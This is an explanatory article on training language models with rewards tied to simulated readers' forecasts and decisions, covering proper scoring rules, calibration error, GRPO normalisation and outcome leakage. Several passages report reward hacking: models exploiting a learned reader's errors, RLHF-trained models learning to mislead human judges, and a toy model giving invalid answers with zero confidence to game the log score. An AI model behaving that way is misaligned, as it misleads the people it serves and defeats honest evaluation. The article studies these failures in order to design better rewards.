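# Training language models by rewarding text that helps simulated readers make accurate decisions

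## What the method is and the terms it needs

Developers can train a language model by asking a reader of its text to forecast an answer or choose an action, then rewarding the model according to how well the forecast or choice fits the truth. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a model that writes a clinical note on a patient. A doctor reads the note, estimates how likely each possible condition is, and picks a treatment. In the example, a standard model that lacks the relevant knowledge names one condition with full confidence, and the doctor treats the wrong illness. Training on the doctor's forecast pushes the model towards notes that cover the plausible conditions and give a rough likelihood for each.

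The doctor needs the likelihoods as well as the best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient has condition A with probability 0.6 and condition B with probability 0.4. Treating for A does 10 units of harm if the patient has B, and treating for B does 4 units of harm if the patient has A. The average harm is then 4 units from treating for A and 2.4 from treating for B, so the doctor should treat for B, even though it is less likely. A note that names A with certainty leads the doctor to treat for A, the worse choice.

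### The training loop

The writer is the model being trained, and the reader is whoever uses its text. One round of training runs as follows, in the notation of Band and colleagues.

1. The writer receives a query $q$, such as a request for a note on this patient.
2. It produces a text $z$, sampled from the probabilities $\pi(z \mid q)$ that its current parameters give to possible texts.
3. The reader meets a question $x$ (what is the correct diagnosis?) and, having read $z$, gives a forecast $f(x,z)$, which is one probability for each possible answer. In some versions the reader chooses an action instead.
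4. The true answer $y$, the outcome, comes from a dataset or from later events.
5. A formula compares the forecast or action with $y$, and the result is the writer's reward.

With two conditions, A and B, the forecast $f(x,z) = [0.2, 0.8]$ assigns 20% to A and 80% to B. Band and colleagues reward the writer with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the actual outcome, which is at most zero. The reward is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$ if the patient has B and $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ if the patient has A.

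The reward does not directly measure the quality of the text. A clumsy note, or one containing a false aside, still earns the top reward if the reader ends up sure of the right condition. The method also assumes that, given the question, the answer $y$ depends on neither $q$ nor $z$. Writing "condition A" does not give the patient condition A, so the writer can raise its reward only by influencing the reader.

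*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to decisions. A person sees a short social media post and a list of features to look for, then judges whether a human or an AI system wrote the post. The writer produces the list (the paper's $e$, which plays the role of $z$ here), and its reward rises with the predicted probability that the person judges correctly. A third version, *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), starts with a clinician who already has a risk score from a computer vision model. The writer selects findings from the radiology report, and their value is how much they improve the best available decision over what the score alone allows.

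Human readers could in principle do step 3 throughout training, but they would be too slow. Shu and colleagues trained for three passes over about 1,130 posts with eight candidate texts for each, which requires about 27,000 readings. These readings couldn't be collected all at once, because each batch of texts is generated only after the previous update of the writer. Their public website took four months to collect 21,263 human decisions. Developers therefore train with a simulated reader, a model that stands in for people. If that model is large and slow, they can train a small surrogate reader to imitate its forecasts, as Band and colleagues did.

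### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to adjust the writer's parameters. For each query, the writer samples several texts, each text gets a reward, and the algorithm makes the better texts more likely. Shu and colleagues use a common variant that compares each text with the others for the same query. They sample eight texts, subtract the average reward from each text's reward, and divide by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. If the texts were eight notes on one patient, those that led the reader to give the right condition a probability of 0.8 would become more likely, and those that led to a probability of 0.3 would become less likely.

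This method can train a model without anyone writing an ideal note. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts reinforcement learning from feedback with instruction tuning, which trains a model to predict, token by token, text like the examples it sees. Reinforcement learning from feedback works on whole responses and marks some of them as worse. Because the score doesn't identify which sentence produced it, training can strengthen any feature that happens to accompany high rewards.

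Some of those features will be ones that only fool the scorer. A simulated reader makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained purely to maximise a learned reward may exploit the errors in it. This is reward hacking: earning high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The standard brake is the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and train the writer to maximise the average of

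$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(z \mid q)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. In the account of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the writer may improve its reward but has to pay for making likely what the starting model found unlikely. The price can be modest. Shu and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.04. At that setting, a text that has become a hundred times likelier than it was at the start costs about 0.18, which is what the writer would gain under a log score by moving the reader from two thirds to 0.8 on the right answer.

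Some recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so because the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. It adds that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the score comes from a learned reward model or a model acting as judge. Training on a reader's forecast carries the same risk, even though the outcome $y$ is a checkable fact, because a learned model reads the text and produces the forecast that is scored against $y$. The penalty can only keep the writer near the kind of text on which that model was reliable.

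### Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) defines a rule as proper if reporting a forecaster's true beliefs gives the best expected score, calculated using those beliefs. The log score and the Brier score (the squared distance between forecast and outcome) are both proper.

Such rules normally reward whoever states the forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), for example, the model outputs a single probability $\hat{p}$ that an event will happen and receives a reward of $-(\hat{p} - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When a writer is trained on a reader's forecasts, the reader states the forecast and the writer receives the reward. Because the rule is proper, the writer's expected reward is still highest when the reader arrives at the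 true probabilities. But propriety does not ensure that the text brings the reader there through true statements, and most of the difficulties with the method arise from this.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a calibrated forecaster gives 40% to something, it happens on 40%. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts $N$ forecasts into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by the probability given to the favoured answer. Within each group one compares the average of that probability (the confidence) with the share of favoured answers that were right (the accuracy), and then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

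$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{|B_j|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_j) - \text{Conf}(B_j)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a reader answers fifty questions with 90% confidence and gets forty right. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.1. If it answers another fifty with 60% confidence and gets thirty right, the gap for those is zero, and the calibration error over all hundred questions is 0.05.

Band and colleagues apply this measure to the reader's forecasts, so the result depends on both the text and the reader. Someone who takes "fairly sure" to mean 95% may make poorly calibrated forecasts from a text that helps another reader make well-calibrated ones.

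Calibration error can also be low when the confidences are useless. Band and colleagues point out that if every confidence equalled the model's average accuracy, the error would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which claims to doubt. For example, a reader might answer two hundred yes-or-no questions using one writer's texts, give 60% to the favoured answer every time, and get 120 right. Using a second writer's texts, the reader gives 90% on fifty questions and gets 45 right, and gives 50% on the other 150 and gets 75 right. Accuracy is the same in both cases, and both calibration errors are zero. But with the second writer's texts, the reader can tell which fifty answers are more reliable, and the average log score is better, at about −0.60 compared with −0.67. This is a good reason to train on the log score and keep calibration error as a diagnostic.

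### What approval and correctness rewards leave out

The older way to train language models for human use is to reward approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the writer trains against that reward model. The writer earns reward for whatever pleases the judges, including a manner unrelated to the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that such training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Shu and colleagues cite two experiments on decision aids by Buçinca and co-workers that also suggest approval is a poor guide to usefulness. In the first (2020), people's trust in explanations and their preferences among them did not predict how well they performed on the same decision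 tasks. In the second (2021), people gave the least favourable ratings to the design that helped them most.

The other common reward is for the model's own correct answers. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and it earns reward if the answer matches the known solution. Any explanation along the way gets credit only for helping the model reach that answer. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed on grade-school mathematics that optimising solutions for correctness alone can make them less legible, that is, harder to follow and check. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also expects the resulting model to be overconfident, because a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise aims at accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule.

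Training models on correctness does help readers somewhat. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often than the approval-trained models did. Writing for a reader has a drawback, because models lose accuracy when developers train them to be checkable. To reduce this loss, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions.

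The clearest comparison comes from Shu and colleagues, who trained four writers from the same starting model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They randomly assigned each of 693 volunteers to one writer, and the volunteers made 7,455 judgements about who had written a post. The figures below are the researchers' estimates, adjusted for the difficulty of the posts and for differences between participants. Random guessing would score 50%.

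| What the reward measured | Accuracy of the human readers |
|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions, from a model of recorded ones | 63.7% (95% interval 60.4 to 66.8) |
| Predicted human decisions, from a model of decisions that an AI system made in the role of a person | 55.1% (50.9 to 59.2) |
| The writer's own correct answers | below 55.1% |
| An AI judge's preference between explanations | 51.0% (47.5 to 54.5) |

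The correctness result is the more informative of the two contrasts because the models already had the ability to judge the cases. Before any of this training, a Qwen model playing the participant judged 76.4% of cases correctly, while people reading explanations from several leading models judged 51.3% correctly. The preference result does not directly test human approval, because an AI judge picked the preferred explanations. It does show one way a preference can go wrong. Even on posts that an AI system had written, the judge chose explanations hinting at a human author in more than 83% of cases. All of these results come from one preprint on one narrow task.

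### Where the idea came from

The scoring half of the method comes from statistics, and Band and colleagues trace it through papers by Brier (1950), Savage (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery (2007). The other half comes from studies, including the Buçinca experiments, that evaluate explanations by whether they help people predict or decide better. By August 2024, people had also proposed evaluating AI systems this way. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), for example, suggested testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after talking with an AI system about related ones.

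Band and colleagues appear to have built the first full training system of this kind for long text, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model. Earlier calibration methods dealt with classification or short answers, where there is one probability to adjust. A paragraph makes many claims, some hedged with numbers and some with words, and has no obvious single probability. The method gets one by asking a reader a question about the paragraph.

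## Choosing the score

Write $S(\hat p, y)$ for the score that a forecast $\hat p$ receives when the outcome is $y$, with higher scores better, and let $p$ stand for the true probabilities. In the definition that Band and colleagues use, the score is proper if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(p,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(\hat p,y)] \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } \hat p,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $\hat p = p$. Training needs the strict version. A score of zero for every forecast is proper, since no forecast beats the true one, but a model could learn nothing from it.

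The log score is strictly proper. The proof uses the inequality $\log t \le t-1$, whose two sides are equal only at $t=1$, and sums over the answers with $p_y > 0$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log \hat p_y] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p_y] &= \sum_y p_y \log\frac{\hat p_y}{p_y} \\
&\le \sum_y p_y\left(\frac{\hat p_y}{p_y}-1\right) = \sum_y \hat p_y - 1 \;\le\; 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Under the logarithmic score, a wrong forecast adds an expected loss equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast. Under the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, it adds the squared error in the probability. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $\hat p$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (\hat p - p)^2$, and only the second term depends on the forecast.

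One natural choice, the linear score, fails the test. It sets the reward to $\hat p_y$, the probability that the reader gave to the outcome. If an event is 80% likely and the reader gives it probability $\hat p$, the expected reward is $0.8\hat p + 0.2(1-\hat p) = 0.2 + 0.6\hat p$, which is highest at $\hat p = 1$. A writer trained on this score would learn to make its readers certain of the event, even though it is only 80% likely.

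### Log, Brier and spherical scores

The spherical score is also strictly proper. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the Euclidean length of the forecast vector, $\hat p_y / \sqrt{\sum_k \hat p_k^2}$. The table gives all three scores for a yes-or-no question, with the Brier score negated so that higher is always better.

| Probability given to the outcome | Log | Brier (negated) | Spherical |
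|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0001 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 0.970 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.25 | 0.707 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.64 | 0.243 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.980 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −0.998 | 0.001 |

The scores differ most when the reader gave the truth a very low probability. Lowering that probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the log score by 2.3 and each of the other two by less than 0.02. The log penalty has no limit, so a reader who gives zero probability to what then happens scores minus infinity.

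That severity suits a clinical note, where the worst result is a doctor who is sure of the wrong illness. It works less well with a simulated reader, because an extreme forecast may be the reader model's own mistake, and a few such forecasts can dominate the update. Developers therefore set a minimum for the log score. Shu and colleagues give the same reward for every probability below about 0.25%.

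A log score with a floor under the probability is no longer exactly proper, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*, a system that trains a model to search the news and forecast events. With a floor at 0.25%, a forecast of zero has a better expected score than an honest one for any event less likely than about 0.7%. Clipping the forecast at both ends, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999, removes that advantage on yes-or-no questions, because forecasts of 0 and 0.001 then score the same.

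### What a text is worth to one reader

Suppose an event's true probability is 80%, and reading a text moves a reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. The reader's expected log score rises from $\log 0.5 = -0.693$ to $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.500$, a gain of 0.193 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). The expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to $0.8(0.2)^2 + 0.2(0.8)^2 = 0.16$.

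If the reader's forecasts match the true probabilities both before and after reading, the average log-score gain equals the mutual information between the text and the answer. Suppose that half of the writer's texts move this reader from 50% to 80% and the other half from 50% to 20%, and that the event then happens 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. The event happens half the time overall, so the starting forecast of 50% was also right. Knowing the text reduces the uncertainty about the outcome from 0.693 nats to 0.500, so the mutual information is 0.193 nats.

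The gain depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who already gave the event 80% gains nothing from the same text, while one who comes down from 95% to 80% gains 0.140 nats, so a text can earn credit by lowering confidence. If the text instead drives the reader who started at 50% to 99%, the expected log score drops to −0.929, which is 0.236 worse than before reading, but the expected Brier score still improves, from 0.25 to 0.196. A developer who worries about overconfident readers therefore has a reason to prefer the log score.

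In practice nobody has to measure the starting forecast, because it is the same for every text about the same question and cancels when the algorithm compares those texts.

### What propriety guarantees

Propriety applies to the reader's forecast, not to the text itself. A writer who believes an event is 80% likely expects the highest reward from text that leads the reader to forecast 80%. Two texts that lead to the same forecast earn the same reward, even if every sentence of one is true and half the sentences of the other are false. If the reader discounts what it reads, an exaggerated text may earn a higher reward than an accurate one.

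Nor does propriety ensure that the writer can bring the reader to the right forecast. A result from Ye and colleagues helps to show what can go wrong. They prove that the expected score a forecaster loses, compared with the best forecast from all the available evidence, splits into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not having found some of the evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from misjudging the evidence found. Their forecaster searches for its own evidence, but the same algebra holds with a text in its place. Let $q$ be the best forecast from everything the writer knows, $q^z$ the rate at which the answer is true when the writer produces text $z$, and $f$ the reader's forecast. With $D(a,b)$ for the expected score lost by forecasting $b$ when $a$ is right, the average loss is

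$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(q, q^z)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D(q^z, f)\bigr].$$

The first term is large when the text leaves out something that matters, and the second is large when the reader draws the wrong conclusion from what the text says. The reward depends only on their sum, so training can lower the sum by adding evidence or by finding phrases that this reader happens to interpret well, but only adding evidence is sure to help other readers.

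### Five scores in the same training set-up

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but training stops well short of it, so the resulting model depends on the score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and changed only the score. They used the three scores above and two from the beta family, which lets the developer choose the range of probabilities where errors count most. Errors count most at low probabilities under Beta(2,8) and near 50% under Beta(8,8). They tested the trained models on 965 further questions, with five forecasts for each.

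| Score used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
| None (the starting model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

For scale, a forecaster who always gave 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with any of the five scores improved on the starting model. The models trained with the log and Brier scores each did best on the score used to train them, but by margins too small to matter. Beta(8,8) clearly did worst. It is strictly proper, but it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 90% from one of 99%, and the model trained with it ended with nearly the same calibration error as it had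 at the start.

The log and Brier versions reached almost the same accuracy in different ways. Turtel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that divides forecast error into systematic bias, missing information and random scatter. Training with the Brier score added the most information about the outcomes, and training with the log score left the least scatter. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low scatter matters more when someone acts on a single forecast, while a noisier model may do well if users can average many forecasts.

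This is weak evidence for ranking the scores. Most of the comparison rests on one training run per score, and average response length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens, so the runs did not use equal computing power. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall score varied with the seed, though the contrast between information and scatter remained. The models also stated their own forecasts, with no reader making forecasts from their text. The log score, which Band and colleagues had chosen, appears to be a sound default.

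### Centring rewards without dividing by their spread

Turtel and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method introduced earlier. Their variant subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample, and this can undo the effect of a proper score.

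For example, suppose an event is 80% likely and the model samples a group of two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The numbers below are what the 90% forecast receives under the log score.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group average | +0.059 | −0.347 | −0.022 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

With centring alone, the 90% forecast loses on average, as it should. Division makes every win and loss the same size. The 90% forecast wins four times in five, and its large penalty in the fifth case shrinks to the size of its gains, so it now wins on average. By the same reasoning, 99% then beats 90%.

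*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this drift in experiments with the log score. In the first, a minimal model learned the rates of 20 categories of random yes-or-no events. With division, the model gave every category either the lowest or the highest probability available, and its calibration error was 0.239. Without division, the error was 0.002. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B forecast whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on cells, and its calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without. Accuracy at a 50% threshold was almost the same either way (0.67 and 0.68 on the gene task), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

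Ye and colleagues worked out the general case. In large groups, dividing by the spread has the same local effect as training towards altered probabilities

$$\tilde q(k) \;\propto\; \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where $q(k)$ is the right probability for answer $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the spread that the rewards would have if $k$ turned out to be true, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around it. A small change in forecast moves the log score four times as much when the event fails as when it happens, so $\sigma$ is four times larger for failure. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.05, and the update pulls towards 94%. The Brier score gives the same ratio and the same 94%, so changing the score does not help. With more than two answers the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between answers.

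These results concern models that state their own probabilities. They should also apply to a model that writes for a reader, because all the texts in a group are scored on the same question and outcome, and division would favour texts that leave the reader overconfident.

Turtel and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, because it sacrifices some forecast quality to keep the model close to its starting point. Their training used no simulated reader, so they didn't need the penalty to guard against a reader's errors.

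### From forecasts to decisions

Readers usually want the forecast in order to do something. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who had to treat for condition A or condition B, can also order a test first, at a loss of 2 units either way:

| Action | Patient has A | Patient has B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 0 | 10 |
| Treat for B | 4 | 0 |
| Test first | 2 | 2 |

The best action under a forecast $f$ is the one with the lowest expected loss, $a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_y f_y L(a,y)$. At the earlier forecast of 60% for A, testing has an expected loss of 2 units and treating for B has 2.4, so testing is now best. Testing is best whenever the probability of A is between 50% and 80%. The doctor should treat for B below that range and for A above it.

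A text that moves the forecast from 60% to 75% doesn't change this doctor's decision. A colleague with a more expensive test would have different thresholds and might act differently, which is a reason to reward the forecast when developers don't know who will read the text. Band and colleagues would ideally train on the losses themselves, but they point out that real losses and realistic pairings of requests with later decisions are hard to obtain.

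Calibration is what connects the two. Let $\delta$ be any rule that picks an action from a forecast. If, among all cases with forecast $v$, the answers occur with exactly the frequencies in $v$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\delta(f),y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k f_k\, L(\delta(f),k)\Bigr].$$

The left side is the reader's actual average loss, and the right side is the loss the reader can calculate from the forecasts alone. In all cases with the same forecast $v$, the rule gives the same action and the answers occur at the rates in $v$, so the two averages agree. They therefore also agree when averaged over all possible $v$. For example, among 100 patients with a calibrated 60% forecast for A, treating everyone for B gives a loss of 4 units in 60 cases, or 2.4 on average, as the doctor expected. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated loss is therefore the best policy anyone can base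 on those forecasts.

An overconfident text leads a reader who trusts it to underestimate the expected loss from a decision. If the doctor reads that the probability of A is 90% when the true rate is 60%, treating for A appears to have an expected loss of 1 unit, but the actual expected loss is 4 units, twice that of the test.

The result comes from *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which also explains why full calibration is not a realistic goal. Checking calibration for every possible forecast requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of answers. The paper proposes a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires only that a given set of decision-makers could not tell the forecasts from the true probabilities. This is equivalent to full calibration if the set includes every possible decision-maker. For decisions with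 a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially.

Band and colleagues prove that weaker forms of calibration give weaker guarantees. The expected calibration error from the previous section measures calibration only for the answer the reader thinks most likely. A reader who gives one condition a 60% chance may be right about it 60% of the time, but have the 30% and 10% for the other two conditions swapped, which matters if one of those is dangerous. Band and colleagues also concede that a nearly optimal log score does not guarantee even these weaker forms of calibration, although training classifiers on the log score tends to produce them in practice.

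### Rewarding the share of readers who choose correctly

If the developer knows the decision, the reward can depend on the choice itself. Shu and colleagues have readers judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a post. They state their goal as expected accuracy, the probability $q$ that a reader of the text chooses correctly, but they train on a different objective, $\log q + 1$ with a floor.

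Suppose the writer receives many posts that it cannot tell apart, and an AI system wrote 70% of them. The writer's text determines what share of readers answer "AI".

| Share of readers who answer "AI" | Expected accuracy | Expected log of the share who are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −0.693 |
| 70% | 58% | −0.611 |
| 90% | 66% | −0.765 |
| 100% | 70% | minus infinity |

Accuracy is highest when everyone gives the likelier answer. The log reward is highest when only 70% do, which lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. Because the log reward is proper, it pulls $q$ towards the true probability, which is appropriate when $q$ is a forecast but not when it is a share of votes. Shu and colleagues' reward has a floor, so a unanimous wrong answer receives a finite penalty instead of minus infinity, but the expected reward for unanimity is still −0.8, compared with 0.39 for a 70% share.

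Shu and colleagues defend the logarithm by noting, correctly, that it keeps the candidate texts for any one post in the same order. It conflicts with expected accuracy only across posts that the writer can't distinguish, where the average of the logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average. On posts where the writer knows the answer, both objectives are highest when every reader chooses it. Shu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call for a comparison with training directly on expected accuracy.

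Their algorithm may reduce the problem by accident, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the result of Ye and colleagues holds for this reward, the division pulls a 70% share towards 84% and then further towards unanimity. Nobody appears to have tested this. A simpler remedy is to reward $q$ itself. This linear score is improper for forecasts, but it is the correct objective when a single choice counts as right or wrong.

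### Scores that need no reader

Two other methods don't need a reader's forecast. The first scores the text's claims against a trusted text. ElicitationGPT, by Wu and Hartline, does this for peer grading, where students review one another's homework and an instructor's review serves as the trusted text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
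2. For each point, the model determines whether the instructor's review of this submission agrees, disagrees or is silent, and does the same for the student's review.
3. The program treats a student's silence as a forecast equal to the base rate, the share of submissions for which the point holds.
4. It applies a proper score to each point and combines the results.

One of the scores Wu and Hartline use gives a student 0.5 for saying nothing. If a point holds for 30% of submissions, agreeing with it scores 1 when it holds and 0.286 when it does not. A student who agrees without having read the homework therefore expects $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.286 = 0.5$, the same as for saying nothing. They proved that honest reporting remains optimal as long as the language model reverses the meaning of a student's statement less than half the time. They also proved, with no assumption about the model's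 errors, that someone with no information can do no better than to say "I don't know".

Many proper scores satisfy these conditions, and some correspond poorly to instructors' grades. Lu and colleagues search among them for the one with the smallest average squared difference from a reference grade given by the instructor or a language model. The fitted score is still proper, and on their peer-grading data it corresponded more closely to the reference grades than the earlier ElicitationGPT scores did.

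This method directly penalizes a false sentence about a point on the list, which is an advantage over scoring a reader's forecast. But it needs a trusted text for every case, and it doesn't penalize false statements about anything off the list. It also makes little use of hedging. Reviews in the data either took a side or were silent, so the scores allow only three answers per point.

The second alternative scores the model's confidence in its own answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call it RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

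$$R = c - (q-c)^2 .$$

If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability. Choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence would earn the full calibration score, but the total reward would be $0$.

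The log score lacks this property. The expected reward becomes $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=0$ and negative for every $p$ up to about 0.65. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer would therefore earn more reward by giving nonsense with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues produced this behaviour in a toy task, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. Trained with the log score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it had 0% accuracy and perfect calibration. Trained with the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy. On real questions, the log version did not collapse, but it did slightly worse than the Brier version.

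The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, which is still poor but better than the correctness-trained model's 0.46.

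RLCR takes less compute than training with a reader and has no simulated reader to fool. However, it attaches one number to one short answer and does not reward an explanation that lets someone else judge a different question. The problem with the log score is also specific to RLCR, where the model picks the answer on which its confidence is scored and can therefore pick an easy one. When a writer trains on a reader's forecast, the developer has already chosen the question and its possible answers, so the writer cannot avoid the log penalty by switching to an easier question.

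## Choosing questions with answers that can be scored

To score a reader's answer, developers need a known outcome to compare it with. They can use quiz questions with known answers, real events that have since resolved, or decisions where someone knows the right choice.

Quiz questions are the easiest to score, because their answers exist before training starts. The only uncertainty comes from limits in the writer's knowledge, so the reward favours texts that report that knowledge and show where it is weak. If a simulated reader can already answer the questions, it will forecast well whatever the text says, so training on them improves the writer little.

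With real events, nobody knew the answer when the evidence appeared, and the reward favours gathering and weighing that evidence. Labelled decisions reward a text for helping with one particular choice. They are also a coarser measure because each action covers a range of beliefs, as with the doctor's choice of treatment. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) shows that a payoff for the action is in effect a score on the belief behind it. If a reader must say whether a person or an AI system wrote a post, moving the reader from 49% to 51% on the right answer changes the payoff completely, while moving the reader from 55% to 95% doesn't change it at all. Shu and colleagues reduce this problem by rewarding the predicted probability that a person chooses correctly.

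### Showing the writer the question or only the topic

Suppose a reader will want to know whether a certain drug is safe with alcohol. If the model writing the text sees this question, it can answer in one sentence and a trusting reader will copy its forecast, so training differs little from teaching the model to state forecasts. The model must work out what a reader may need if it sees only a request for a paragraph about the drug.

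Suppose a reader may face any of ten yes-or-no questions about the drug, all equally likely, and without help assigns a 50% probability to the right answer for each. A narrow text raises that probability to 95% for one question and leaves the other nine at 50%. A broad text raises it to 70% for all ten. The narrow text is better if the writer knows that its question is coming (a log score of −0.05 against −0.36), but the broad text has the better average score if the writer knows only the topic (−0.36 against −0.63).

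Band and colleagues turn each quiz question into an open query, which hides the exact question from the writing model. Shu and colleagues tell their writing model what the reader must decide, but it has to supply features for the reader to look for.

Scoring each text on more questions makes the reward less noisy without changing its average. The narrow text wins one time in ten when one question is drawn at random from the ten, but it never wins when two different questions are drawn, because its best possible average is then −0.37. Each added question requires another forecast for every candidate text, so eight candidates and five questions require forty forecasts. All the candidates should be scored on the same questions, because otherwise a text may win only because its questions were easier.

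The choice of questions also determines what counts as useful. A warning about a rare side effect earns credit only on questions that ask about it, and if the questions follow a pattern, the writing model may learn to tailor its text to that pattern.

### Leakage from after the event

Developers can't wait months for each reward, so they train on events that have already happened and try to hide the result from the model. The result can leak through the evidence, the wording of the question, or the model's earlier training. A model trained on leaked results would learn to sound more confident than its evidence justifies.

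*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes a pipeline built on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, an online market where people bet on events. For each question, the researchers picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. For the 1,265 test questions, they also made sure that every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved, and they used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for headlines that revealed something nobody could have known at the time.

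The way questions are selected can also leak their answers. If resolved questions are collected in June, "Will the minister resign before December?" will be among them only if the minister has already resigned, so every such question in the collection has the answer yes. The researchers therefore kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

The researchers trained the model on each question once, in order of date. They avoided a second pass because a model already trained on the outcomes would memorize them instead of learning to forecast.

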